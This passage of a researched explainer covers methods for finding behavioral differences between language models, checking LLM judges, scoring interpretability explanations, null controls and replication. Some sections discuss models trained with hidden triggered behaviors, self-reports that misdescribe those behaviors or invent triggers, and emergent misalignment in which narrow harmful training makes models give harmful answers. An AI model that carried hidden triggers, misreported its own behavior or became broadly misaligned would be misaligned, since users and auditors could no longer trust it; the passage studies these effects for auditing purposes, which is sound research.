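GPT-5 sometimes wrote rules with an unclear or reversed direction. The judge could still use such a rule to tell the models apart, but it got them backwards, which gave an AUC below 0.5. Only rules with an AUC above 0.5 can pass the test, so these rules were rejected.

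Finally, GPT-5 condenses the surviving rules into a short list of themes. The themes are easier to read than the rules, but the program doesn't test them.

### Thirty-six planted personas

To test the program on known differences, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy instructed to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist or a believer in Hinduism. They tested 36 personas, with four runs each. Each persona had its own context of related prompts, so for any one persona, the other 35 contexts were about something else.

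On average, 34.6 of these 35 contexts yielded a validated rule. The rules had an average AUC of 0.94 on new prompts from their own context and 0.88 on other contexts.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then decided whether each validated rule described the planted persona. Every run produced at least one rule that did, but on average about 65% of the contexts produced one. The rules that did not describe the persona usually described a related but less specific trait. They still separated the models well, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the rules that did.

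In one example, the prompt was a statement that attraction to people of the same gender is natural. The original model agreed and added that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. The copy with the Hindu persona discussed the Vedas and righteous conduct. GPT-5 identified the Hindu perspective, but it could have written other rules that also separated the two models. The rule "Model 1 speaks as a neutral AI, and Model 2 speaks as a person with beliefs" would fit many of the other personas equally well. If GPT-5 had written "Model 2 is politically conservative", the judge might still have matched most answers on this topic to the right model, even though the description was wrong.

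A rule can therefore have a high AUC and still misdescribe the change. An experimenter could test the rule further by adding a third model. For example, a rule that accurately describes a model with a Hindu persona should also distinguish it from a model with a Buddhist one.

Recovery was 88% for the persona with a desire to influence the world but only 10% for the one opposed to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was reluctant to express that view. The 65% average also depends on what counts as a match. When two authors labeled 60 rules themselves, they disagreed on 23% of them.

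### Three real changes

Pope and colleagues then studied three real changes: training a Llama model on another model's written reasoning, editing ten of a Llama model's stored facts, and training a model to forget Harry Potter. The first two were described earlier. The table gives the average number of validated rules for three sets of prompts: statements about personality and values, unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, and questions that invite common misconceptions.

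| Change | Statements (135 rules proposed) | Unfinished sentences (50) | Misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on written reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model often brought up Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union where they didn't belong, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where a man lived when he died. Scores on a standard test that measures only whether a model agrees with each personality statement had changed by an average of only about 1.5 percentage points, so the longer answers evidently contained differences that the test didn't detect.

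The model that had forgotten Harry Potter left more sentences unfinished, gave vaguer answers and made more factual errors. None of the validated rules mentioned Harry Potter.

The zero in the table means that GPT-5 proposed 135 rules and none passed the test. Pope and colleagues take this as a sign that their program doesn't report false differences when there is no effect. The result is encouraging, but the unfinished sentences showed that the model had changed, so there was a difference to find. The test could also have missed small differences. By the researchers' own approximation, if only one of the 135 rules were true, it would need an AUC of about 0.60 to pass.

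### What makes a rule useful

Kempf and colleagues compared two methods of model diffing, which means finding systematic differences between two models' behavior. In one, a language model lists the differences between pairs of answers, and a program groups similar differences and summarizes each group as a rule. The other uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that appear more often in one model's answers. For both, they used 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations to find rules and another 500 to test them.

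The researchers evaluate the rules on three criteria. Generalization is how well a rule predicts new answers. Interestingness is how much a practitioner would care if the rule were true. Level of abstraction runs from single characters, as in "uses '|' more often", to broad habits of reasoning. Three language models rate interestingness and abstraction from 1 to 5, and the researchers average their ratings.

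They measure generalization with two numbers. Frequency is the share of answer pairs in which the judge finds the behavior more strongly in one answer than in the other. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the judge picks the model the rule names. A combined score similar to one from earlier work would be

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A rule that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, the same as a rule that applies to every pair but is right only 55% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

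The combined score can also rank an important behavior low because it is rare. One comparison was between a Qwen model and a copy trained on risky financial advice. The rule that the copy gives harmful or unethical advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, for a combined score of 0.034. The rule that the copy's answers are shorter had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%, for a score of 0.73.

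The language-model method and the autoencoder method did about equally well on generalization and interestingness in most comparisons, but the language-model method produced more abstract rules and usually had a higher acceptance rate. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method produced the rule that the newer version organizes information in tables, while the autoencoder method produced the rule that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters. Both rules were correct, and in a simple count, tables appeared in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's.

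Both methods failed to detect that researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume its user is a woman. The methods did find real side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to reveal the assumption, and the model seldom expressed it even on those, so a better judge would not have helped.

### Asking a model about itself

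A model's description of its own behavior is also a machine-written rule. Madras and colleagues tested such descriptions on the recipe task and most failed, so an experimenter should treat them as hypotheses.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tried to improve these hypotheses in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They used eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behavior and one without. One of the seven replied in French whenever the prompt contained a special marker.

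An existing method, the introspection adapter, is a small set of extra weights that an auditor can attach to a new model. Its developers trained it on many models with known hidden behaviors. Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter for each model, using the data that gave the model its behavior. They measure how the model's activations on that data differ from those on ordinary prompts, then train the adapter to reproduce this difference while the model describes itself. The training also keeps the model from performing the behavior instead of describing it. For example, a model that learned to reply in French should describe that behavior in English.

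Each version answered 100 general questions about its behavior five times. The new method reduced the hallucination rate, the share of all answers that confidently described a wrong behavior, from 0.59 to 0.29. With the older adapter, the model that replied in French never reported doing so. At least 99% of its answers described some other behavior, so asking it again would not have helped.

The self-reports seem to depend on what the model has learned. When the researchers tested the French model at five stages of training, it gave a correct report on no more than 8% of the questions until it had largely learned the behavior. After that, it did so on more than half.

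A report judged correct may still contain a false rule. With both adapters, models often named the right behavior but invented its trigger, such as "when the user greets me in Spanish". The judge checked only the behavior, so invented triggers don't count as errors in the main results. An auditor should therefore test the two parts separately, first looking for the behavior and then, in this example, comparing prompts with and without a Spanish greeting.

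The size of the improvement also depends on who labels the answers. Four people and two other language models relabeled a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The older adapter hallucinated 2.03 times as often as the new one by the original judge's labels, but 1.27 to 1.67 times as often by the raters' labels, depending on which raters were counted. The raters' labels reversed which method did better for one of the seven behaviors.

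### Checking a judge

The usual check is to have people label a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's labels. Simple agreement can be misleading, because a judge that never reports flattery will agree with people 95% of the time if only 5% of answers are flattering. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the persona experiment, the two human raters had a kappa of 0.55 with each other, and of 0.67 and 0.53 with the judge. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but a kappa of 0.55 between the human raters also means the question was hard to answer consistently.

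A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the sample used to test it. Crayton tested an automatic scorer on two samples and got an F1 score of 0.67 on one with many difficult answers and 0.92 on a balanced one. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect scorer gets 1. Difficult answers help find a judge's weaknesses, but they don't show how often it errs on ordinary answers.

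Suppose two models behave identically, but a judge picks the first answer in 60% of pairs. If model A's answer always comes first, 500 pairs will give strong evidence (p below 0.00001) for a difference that doesn't exist. Kempf and colleagues prevent this by randomizing the order of the answers, and they don't tell the judge which model the rule favors. To check a judge that rates one answer at a time, an experimenter can swap "Model 1" and "Model 2" in the rule. An AUC of 0.9 should then fall to about 0.1. If it stays high, the judge isn't using the rule as intended.

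Repeating an experiment with a judge from another model family can show how much the findings depend on the original judge. Pope and colleagues repeated their three comparisons with two other judges. All three judges found the most differences for the model trained on written reasoning and the fewest for the model made to forget Harry Potter. But for the model with edited facts, the Qwen judge validated an average of 29 rules per set of prompts, while a Gemini judge validated 14 and GPT-5 nano 17. The ranking of the models was therefore much more reliable than any one list of rules.

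The same judge can also give inconsistent labels to similar texts. In Kempf and colleagues' study, two travel guides to Morocco advised modest clothing, "especially for women". The same judge labeled one guide as assuming a female reader and the other as not assuming one.

### When a judge makes more mistakes about one model

In the earlier hedging example, a judge created a false difference by missing more hedges in French than in English. A judge can also create a false difference between two models by raising more false alarms for one than for the other. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because the judge may react to a difference in style.

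Suppose an original model and a retrained one both flatter users in 20% of their answers. The judge recognizes 90% of the flattering answers from either model. It also wrongly labels some ordinary answers as flattering, and it does so more often for the retrained model, which has a warmer tone:

| | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of flattery | 20% | 20% |
| Flattering answers the judge recognizes | 90% | 90% |
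| Ordinary answers it calls flattering | 5% | 15% |
| Rate the judge reports | 22% | 30% |

The last row is the sum of the correct detections and the false alarms. For the retrained model, that is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.30. The judge's results therefore show a difference of 8 percentage points where there is none. With 1,000 answers from each model, that difference has a p-value of about 0.00005.

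If the experimenter knows the judge's error rates for each model, the calculation can be reversed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

This gives (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 20% for the original model and (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 20% for the retrained one, which removes the false difference.

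But the experimenter may save money by having people check the judge only on the original model's answers, then use those error rates to correct both models' results. The retrained model's corrected rate is then (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 29%, and the false difference grows from 8 points to more than 9.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A Mistral judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. A judge from a second family put it 11.5 points behind, so agreement between the judges would have been misleading. Correcting the Mistral judge's scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. A correction based on separate reference labels for each model got the direction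 right but exaggerated Gemma's lead to about 15 points.

The same problem can arise when one model responds to two kinds of prompt. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then compared how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up messages. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.92, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt. With only 48 answers per type, the variation could be due to chance.

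The more direct evidence comes from a comparison on the same 300 questions and models. According to the automatic scorer, a message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. When a separate language model relabeled all the answers, the difference was 2.3 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. Two other differences kept their direction after relabeling. No people labeled these answers, so the relabeled figures may also be wrong.

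Crayton recommends relabeling matched answers from both conditions to check the exact difference a study will report. This takes a lot of work, but error rates from a small sample may be too uncertain to use for corrections. With 48 labeled answers per condition, one corrected difference was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

Counting can sometimes replace a judge, as it did for tables and recipe lengths. To measure flattery, for example, an experimenter could count the answers that open with praise. This would be more reliable than using a judge, but it would support only a rule about opening praise, since a model can flatter people in other ways.

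## Machine-written explanations of a model's internal parts, and controls with nothing to find

Language models also write rules about the parts inside other models. Each part's output is a number that researchers can read directly from the network, so they don't need a judge model to measure it. The difficulty is in describing when that number is high.

A neural network processes text as long lists of numbers. A neuron is one position in a list, and its activation is the number there for a given piece of text. Many neurons are active for several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) turned the 2,304 numbers in one layer of the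 model Gemma 2 2B into 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

An explanation such as "active on years from 2000 to 2003" is a rule about a neuron or feature. The inputs are texts, the output is the activation, and a language model infers the rule from a limited sample. The same text always produces the same activation, so the only source of randomness is the choice of texts.

### Explain, simulate, score

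In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. The procedure had three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads texts with the neuron's activation next to each token and writes a short explanation.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the explanation and some texts without the activations, and predicts the activation for each token.
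3. **Score.** A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the predictions are useless.

In their own account, reprinted in AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), the researchers acknowledge that the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly and that people wrote better ones than GPT-4. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them.

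Simulation is expensive because it requires a prediction for every token, so later researchers introduced two cheaper scores. In detection, a language model is given the explanation and identifies the texts in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the words that activate the feature. The research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

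All these scores depend on which texts the test includes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the original score used only ten texts, five in which the neuron was highly active and five chosen at random. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

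### One neuron with three meanings

An explanation can also fail because all the texts behind it come from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Of 164,246 sentences from the question site Quora, those that activated the neuron most included several questions about the meaning of songs. In a collection of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

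An experimenter with only the Quora data could easily have concluded that the neuron detects questions about songs. Testing more Quora questions would probably have confirmed this, because the error was in extending the rule to all kinds of text.

The researchers checked how common this was. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the program had picked them. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained random sentences, and some contained the sentences that scored highest on a random direction, which is a random weighted mix of all 768 neurons in the layer.

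| How the program chose the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns in the top sentences were real, but a random mix of neurons produced them just as often as a single neuron did. Across the study's four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

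Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. If we treat each sentence's 768 activations as coordinates, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. Within a dataset, the sentences farthest out in any direction are likely to be neighbors, so they tend to share a topic. In another dataset, different sentences lie farthest out in that direction, so the topic they share is different.

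The researchers recommend testing explanations on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings may avoid the illusion because they come from varied text and concern neurons that predict one particular word. But it accepts that the problem could remain if a neuron's strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

### Errors in both directions

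Huang and colleagues tested explanations from the 2023 project much more strictly. They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the total. They ran two tests on each neuron because an explanation can be wrong in two ways.

For the first test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. The neuron was active on 64% of them. One neuron, supposedly for four-digit years, was active on 1959 in one sentence but not on 2003 in another. For the second test, the researchers searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and the explanation covered only 50% of them. Among these high-scoring explanations, the original score also didn't predict which would do better (the correlation was −0.1).

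A neuron can also match a concept without affecting how the model uses that concept. To test for an effect, Huang and colleagues gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" but replaced a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

They found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's answer in this way. They also changed groups of neurons, choosing the neurons whose explanations mentioned the concept and scored highest. On most tasks, this worked about as well as changing the same number of random neurons. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept worked much better.

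Anyone who used the explanations to decide which neurons to edit would have done about as well by choosing at random. Some of the explanations may still be accurate, because a network can spread a concept across hundreds of neurons, and changing one may then do little. CHIVE's tests of activation-reading tools, described earlier, were similarly disappointing.

Some explanations were too vague to test properly. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Over 30% of all the explanations contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in something more exact, such as a programming language.

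### Close negative examples

Testing an explanation on random texts is a poor way to check whether it is too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on the names of French desserts, but its explanation is "words about food". A test uses 50 texts that name French desserts and 50 random texts, one of which mentions food. A model that follows the explanation will classify 99 of the 100 texts correctly. If the experimenter replaces the random texts with 50 about soups and stews, the model will get only 50 right, which is no better than guessing.

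The texts about soups and stews are close negative examples, which resemble the texts that activate the feature but don't activate it. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) developed a way to find such sentences automatically by measuring similarity. Their tests exposed biases in existing methods, whose explanations tended to be too broad and to fail to account for features with several meanings. They improved the explanations by splitting them into components and revising them repeatedly.

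Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched prompts that shouldn't for each explanation, then revises the explanation up to four times. In one case, the first explanation was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the feature turned out to depend on informal French.

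A revised explanation ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But four revisions competed against one original, so a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five explanations were equally good and the ranking were random. The French example is therefore better evidence than these win rates that revision helps.

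Counterexamples are especially useful when the supposed concept is sophisticated. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. They inserted particular tokens into other text to see whether the features became active, and searched for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that such features can reflect simpler patterns that merely accompany reasoning.

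### The dead salmon

Better examples test one explanation at a time, while a null control tests the whole discovery procedure. A null control runs the procedure on a system or dataset that doesn't contain the pattern the procedure is supposed to find, so anything it reports there is a false discovery.

In the most famous null control, neuroscientists in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, a standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

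The paper repeats this with a BERT network whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Some combinations of activations had p-values below 0.05. These results would probably not remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and neither would the salmon's.

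A second result is harder to dismiss. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts sentiment from the random network's activations, and it did better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen. A random network still treats the same word the same way each time, so "awful" produces a meaningless but consistent list of numbers, and a probe can learn that these numbers usually come with bad reviews.

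A fair test therefore has to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. If B random networks go through the same analysis, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained network's score, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to reach the 5% level.

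Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing in a test with 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random networks, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, since much of that information was already present in the words and the random networks passed it on.

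### What a random network inherits

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the explanation scores themselves could detect a random network. They used language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
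- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start) left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time

They trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens for each version, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test the explanations. For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained network and all three kinds of random network overlapped. Only the version with noisy embeddings scored close to chance.

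Many features of the random networks were active on a single word or part of a word, such as "papers" or "trainers". These features are easy to explain and test, but some of the explanations were still strange. The strongest examples for one feature all contained "Stark", as in Tony Stark and the town of Starkville, but the explanation was about people or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues consider two possible reasons why random networks have such features. One is that language already has the structure that sparse autoencoders are designed to find, since each text contains only a few of the many possible words and topics, and random weights can preserve this structure. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few active concepts z, so that x = Dz for some table of numbers D. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the table but keeps the same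 few concepts active. The other is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Tests on small artificial networks gave some support to both explanations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a clear example of inheritance. It describes predicting the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. The trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training the layers helped, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

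So an explanation of a random network can be true. "Active on the word 'papers'" may be an accurate description, but it isn't evidence that the model learned to compute something. Heap and colleagues say their results don't show that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

The variety of tokens that activated a feature did separate the trained model from the random networks. In the trained model, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect from more abstract concepts, while in the random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. Some of the trained model's features covered many different words and still had good explanations. Scores for random networks were relatively low in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer networks had found that the scores distinguished trained networks from random ones quite well.

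Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment by keeping the trained language model and making part of the sparse autoencoder random. In one version, for example, the features' directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The scores hardly fell:

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations it reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
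| Quality of the explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features identify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise editing of the model through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random autoencoders could still learn a lot. Some learned when each feature should be active, and those that had to stay close to their starting directions could still get up to 36% of each direction's squared length from training. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against the features. A score of 0.90 doesn't prove that an autoencoder found the model's own concepts if a largely random one gets 0.87.

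### Choosing a control

Different null controls remove different things, so each catches a different error:

| Control | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | crediting training with a pattern that comes from the text or the network's design | a wrong description of something the model did learn |
| Shuffled labels | patterns that arise by chance because the search tried many possibilities | patterns inherited from the text |
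| Two copies of the same model | false differences due to random sampling, the order of answers or a faulty test | a judge that makes more mistakes about one model's style |

The film-review probe shows why the first two controls aren't interchangeable. Shuffling the "positive" and "negative" labels among the reviews breaks the link between "awful" and bad reviews. A probe on the random BERT would then do no better than guessing, so its original accuracy would look like a real discovery. In a sense it is, since the words do predict the sentiment, but only the comparison with random weights shows that BERT's training wasn't needed.

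Shuffling the labels is usually the easiest control for rules about outputs. If the discovery agent receives recipe pairs with the labels "French" and "English" randomly swapped, as in the multiverse analysis, any rule it reports about the language is false.

Two copies of the same model are the natural control for programs that compare models, such as the one by Pope and colleagues. This would be a cleaner check than their comparison with the model that had unlearned Harry Potter, because that model really had changed. Any difference found between identical copies is false, so with a false discovery rate of 5%, no more than 5% of these comparisons should produce any rules. Checking this takes many runs, because even after 20 comparisons with no false rules, the 95% upper bound on the share that would produce one is 14%.

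A similar check is to score the same thing twice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin reran a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders on an unchanged autoencoder with new random seeds. He also used artificial autoencoders with known answers and checked whether the tests could tell different stages of training apart. Two of the tests failed more than one of these checks, and he recommends that researchers stop using them.

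*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists further controls, including partly trained models and random rotations. A rotation keeps all the information in a layer but mixes the neurons together, much like the random directions in the BERT study, so it can test a claim that individual neurons are special. Several of these controls need no retraining and no more computation than running the model once. None of them helps researchers choose between explanations that fit equally well, which is the identifiability problem discussed earlier.

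### When the true answer is known

A procedure that never reports anything will pass every null control, so researchers also need controls in which they know there is something to find and what it is.

FIND, a 2023 benchmark, consists of artificial functions with known descriptions, some of which imitate neurons. In an example from MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, a neuron's true description is "selective for ground transportation". An agent tries words such as "tree", "happiness" and "car", and finds that "car" gives the highest value. It then tests planes and boats, and might conclude that the neuron is selective for road transportation, but not air or sea travel. If the agent never tries "train", it can't discover that this rule is too narrow.

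The 2023 agents described almost half of the functions inaccurately. They often captured a function's general behavior but missed details, especially where it was noisy or irregular, probably because they tried too few inputs there. Giving them relevant inputs to start with improved their accuracy considerably. Today's models would probably do better, but they would still have to choose the right inputs.

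Other tests of this kind have had mixed results. Singh and colleagues' method, described in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (2023), often recovered the true explanations of artificial modules. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and others rare. All four kinds of sparse autoencoder they tested reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

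A method that succeeds on artificial functions could still fail on a real network, which may be far messier. Failure on artificial functions is more informative, because a method that can't find a simple rule researchers planted is unlikely to be reliable on harder ones.

### Knockoffs

A null control usually tests a whole procedure, but knockoffs, a method from statistics, give each feature its own control. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to find features that help predict whether a film review is positive.

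He started with 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia-70M and kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences. For each feature, a program generated a knockoff, which is a fake feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the sentiment. A single classifier then received all 1,024 real and fake features and gave each one a weight. The score for feature j is

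W_j = the size of the real feature's weight − the size of its knockoff's weight.

If a real feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is no more likely to beat its knockoff than to lose to it, so W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with scores of −t or lower therefore estimates how many useless features have scores of t or higher. The method picks the smallest t for which

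(1 + the number of scores at or below −t) / (the number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1,

which keeps the false discovery rate at 10%. Here t was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features lost to their knockoffs by that much, because a twelfth would have pushed the ratio to 13/129, just over 10%.

The guarantee requires knowing how the real features are distributed, because the fake features (knockoffs) must match that distribution. Enkhbayar approximated it with a normal distribution (a bell curve), using correlations estimated from the data. But sparse features are zero much of the time, and a bell curve has no spike at zero. A real feature and its knockoff can therefore differ in ways unrelated to sentiment, and the true false discovery rate may be above or below 10%. All the results also come from one random seed, and another set of knockoffs might lead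 to a somewhat different selection of features.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% don't. The second figure doesn't follow, because a useful feature can fail the test if its effect is weak or if other features carry the same information. The method also didn't test the other 32,256 features, which may include rare but important ones.

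Even a correct selection shows only that a feature helps predict the label, not that the language model uses the feature or that training created it. In a network with random weights, a feature for the word "awful" could also correctly pass the knockoff test, because the word predicts bad reviews.

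## What counts as replicating a finding about a model

Running Enkhbayar's program again with the same random seed should return the same 129 sentiment features, while a new seed might return a somewhat different set. People call both checks replication, but only the second could reveal that the program selected some features by chance.

### Six ways to repeat an experiment

Suppose a team reports that a target model's French ratatouille recipe is longer than its English one in 62 of 100 pairs. A second experimenter can check this in at least six ways:

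| What the second experimenter does | What success shows | What failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the original code on the saved answers | The published numbers follow from those answers | The code contains an error, or the report leaves something out |
| Sends the same prompts again | The result on these prompts was not a lucky sample | The first sample was lucky, or the model has changed |
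| Writes new prompts for the same condition | The rule does not depend on the original wordings | The original prompts were unusual, or the rule is too broad |
| Tests another version of the model | The rule covers more than one version | The versions differ, or the rule was never true |
| Changes the analysis, for example the judge model | The conclusion does not depend on that choice | One analysis is faulty, or the two measure different things |
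| Leaves the work to a new team | The result does not depend on the first team's unwritten habits | Either team made a mistake, or the report omits something important |

The third check is often the most useful, because many studies rely on a small set of prompts. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) is about emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful examples make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The original experiments put the same eight examples in every prompt. The researchers then drew ten new, non-overlapping sets of eight and asked 64 questions with each set. When the finance examples appeared as demonstrations, 32.4% of the scored answers were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same content appeared as documents. The sports examples gave almost the same result. The confidence intervals allowed for variation between questions and between sets of examples, so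 the finding doesn't depend on the original eight.

A new team may confirm one part of a finding and not another. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but did not find the sudden internal change that an earlier study had linked to its start. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but most of this quick recovery came from differences in answer length in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

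Changing the analysis can show that one number combines several findings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the usual misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cutoff and the choice of prompts, and that it can count a loss of ability as a change in behavior. Two models with similar rates can also misbehave in quite different ways. The study trained each combination of model and dataset with only one random seed. Testing a claim about what a training method does requires new training runs, because new answers from the same trained model can't show whether that run was unusual.

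### When the second result is weaker

Suppose the second experimenter tests 100 new pairs and the French recipe is longer in 57. This differs from the first result by only 5 percentage points, less than the standard error of the difference, which is about 7. Many people would still call it a failed replication, because the p-value is about 0.10 and so the result isn't significant. But if the experimenters planned both tests in advance, they can combine them into 119 of 200, which gives p = 0.004, stronger evidence for the rule than the first test alone.

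Replications also fail because experimenters make them too small. Because of the winner's curse, an experimenter who gets a significant result from 20 pairs may believe that the share is 78% when it is really 60%. The experimenter would then calculate that another 20 pairs have a 73% chance of confirming the rule, when the real chance is 13%.

It therefore helps to report the size of each effect as well as whether it passed a threshold. A replication that finds 51% with a narrow margin of error counts heavily against a claim of 62%, while one that finds 57% in 100 pairs hardly counts against it.

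### Behaviors that didn't come back

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models in their benchmark to have a hidden behavior, then used resampling to check whether this training had accidentally added others. A language model read 11,060 transcripts of the auditing agent's investigations and flagged anything unexpected. The researchers then tried to get the affected models to repeat the flagged behaviors. With one exception, the behaviors appeared in under 1% of about 17,000 new answers.

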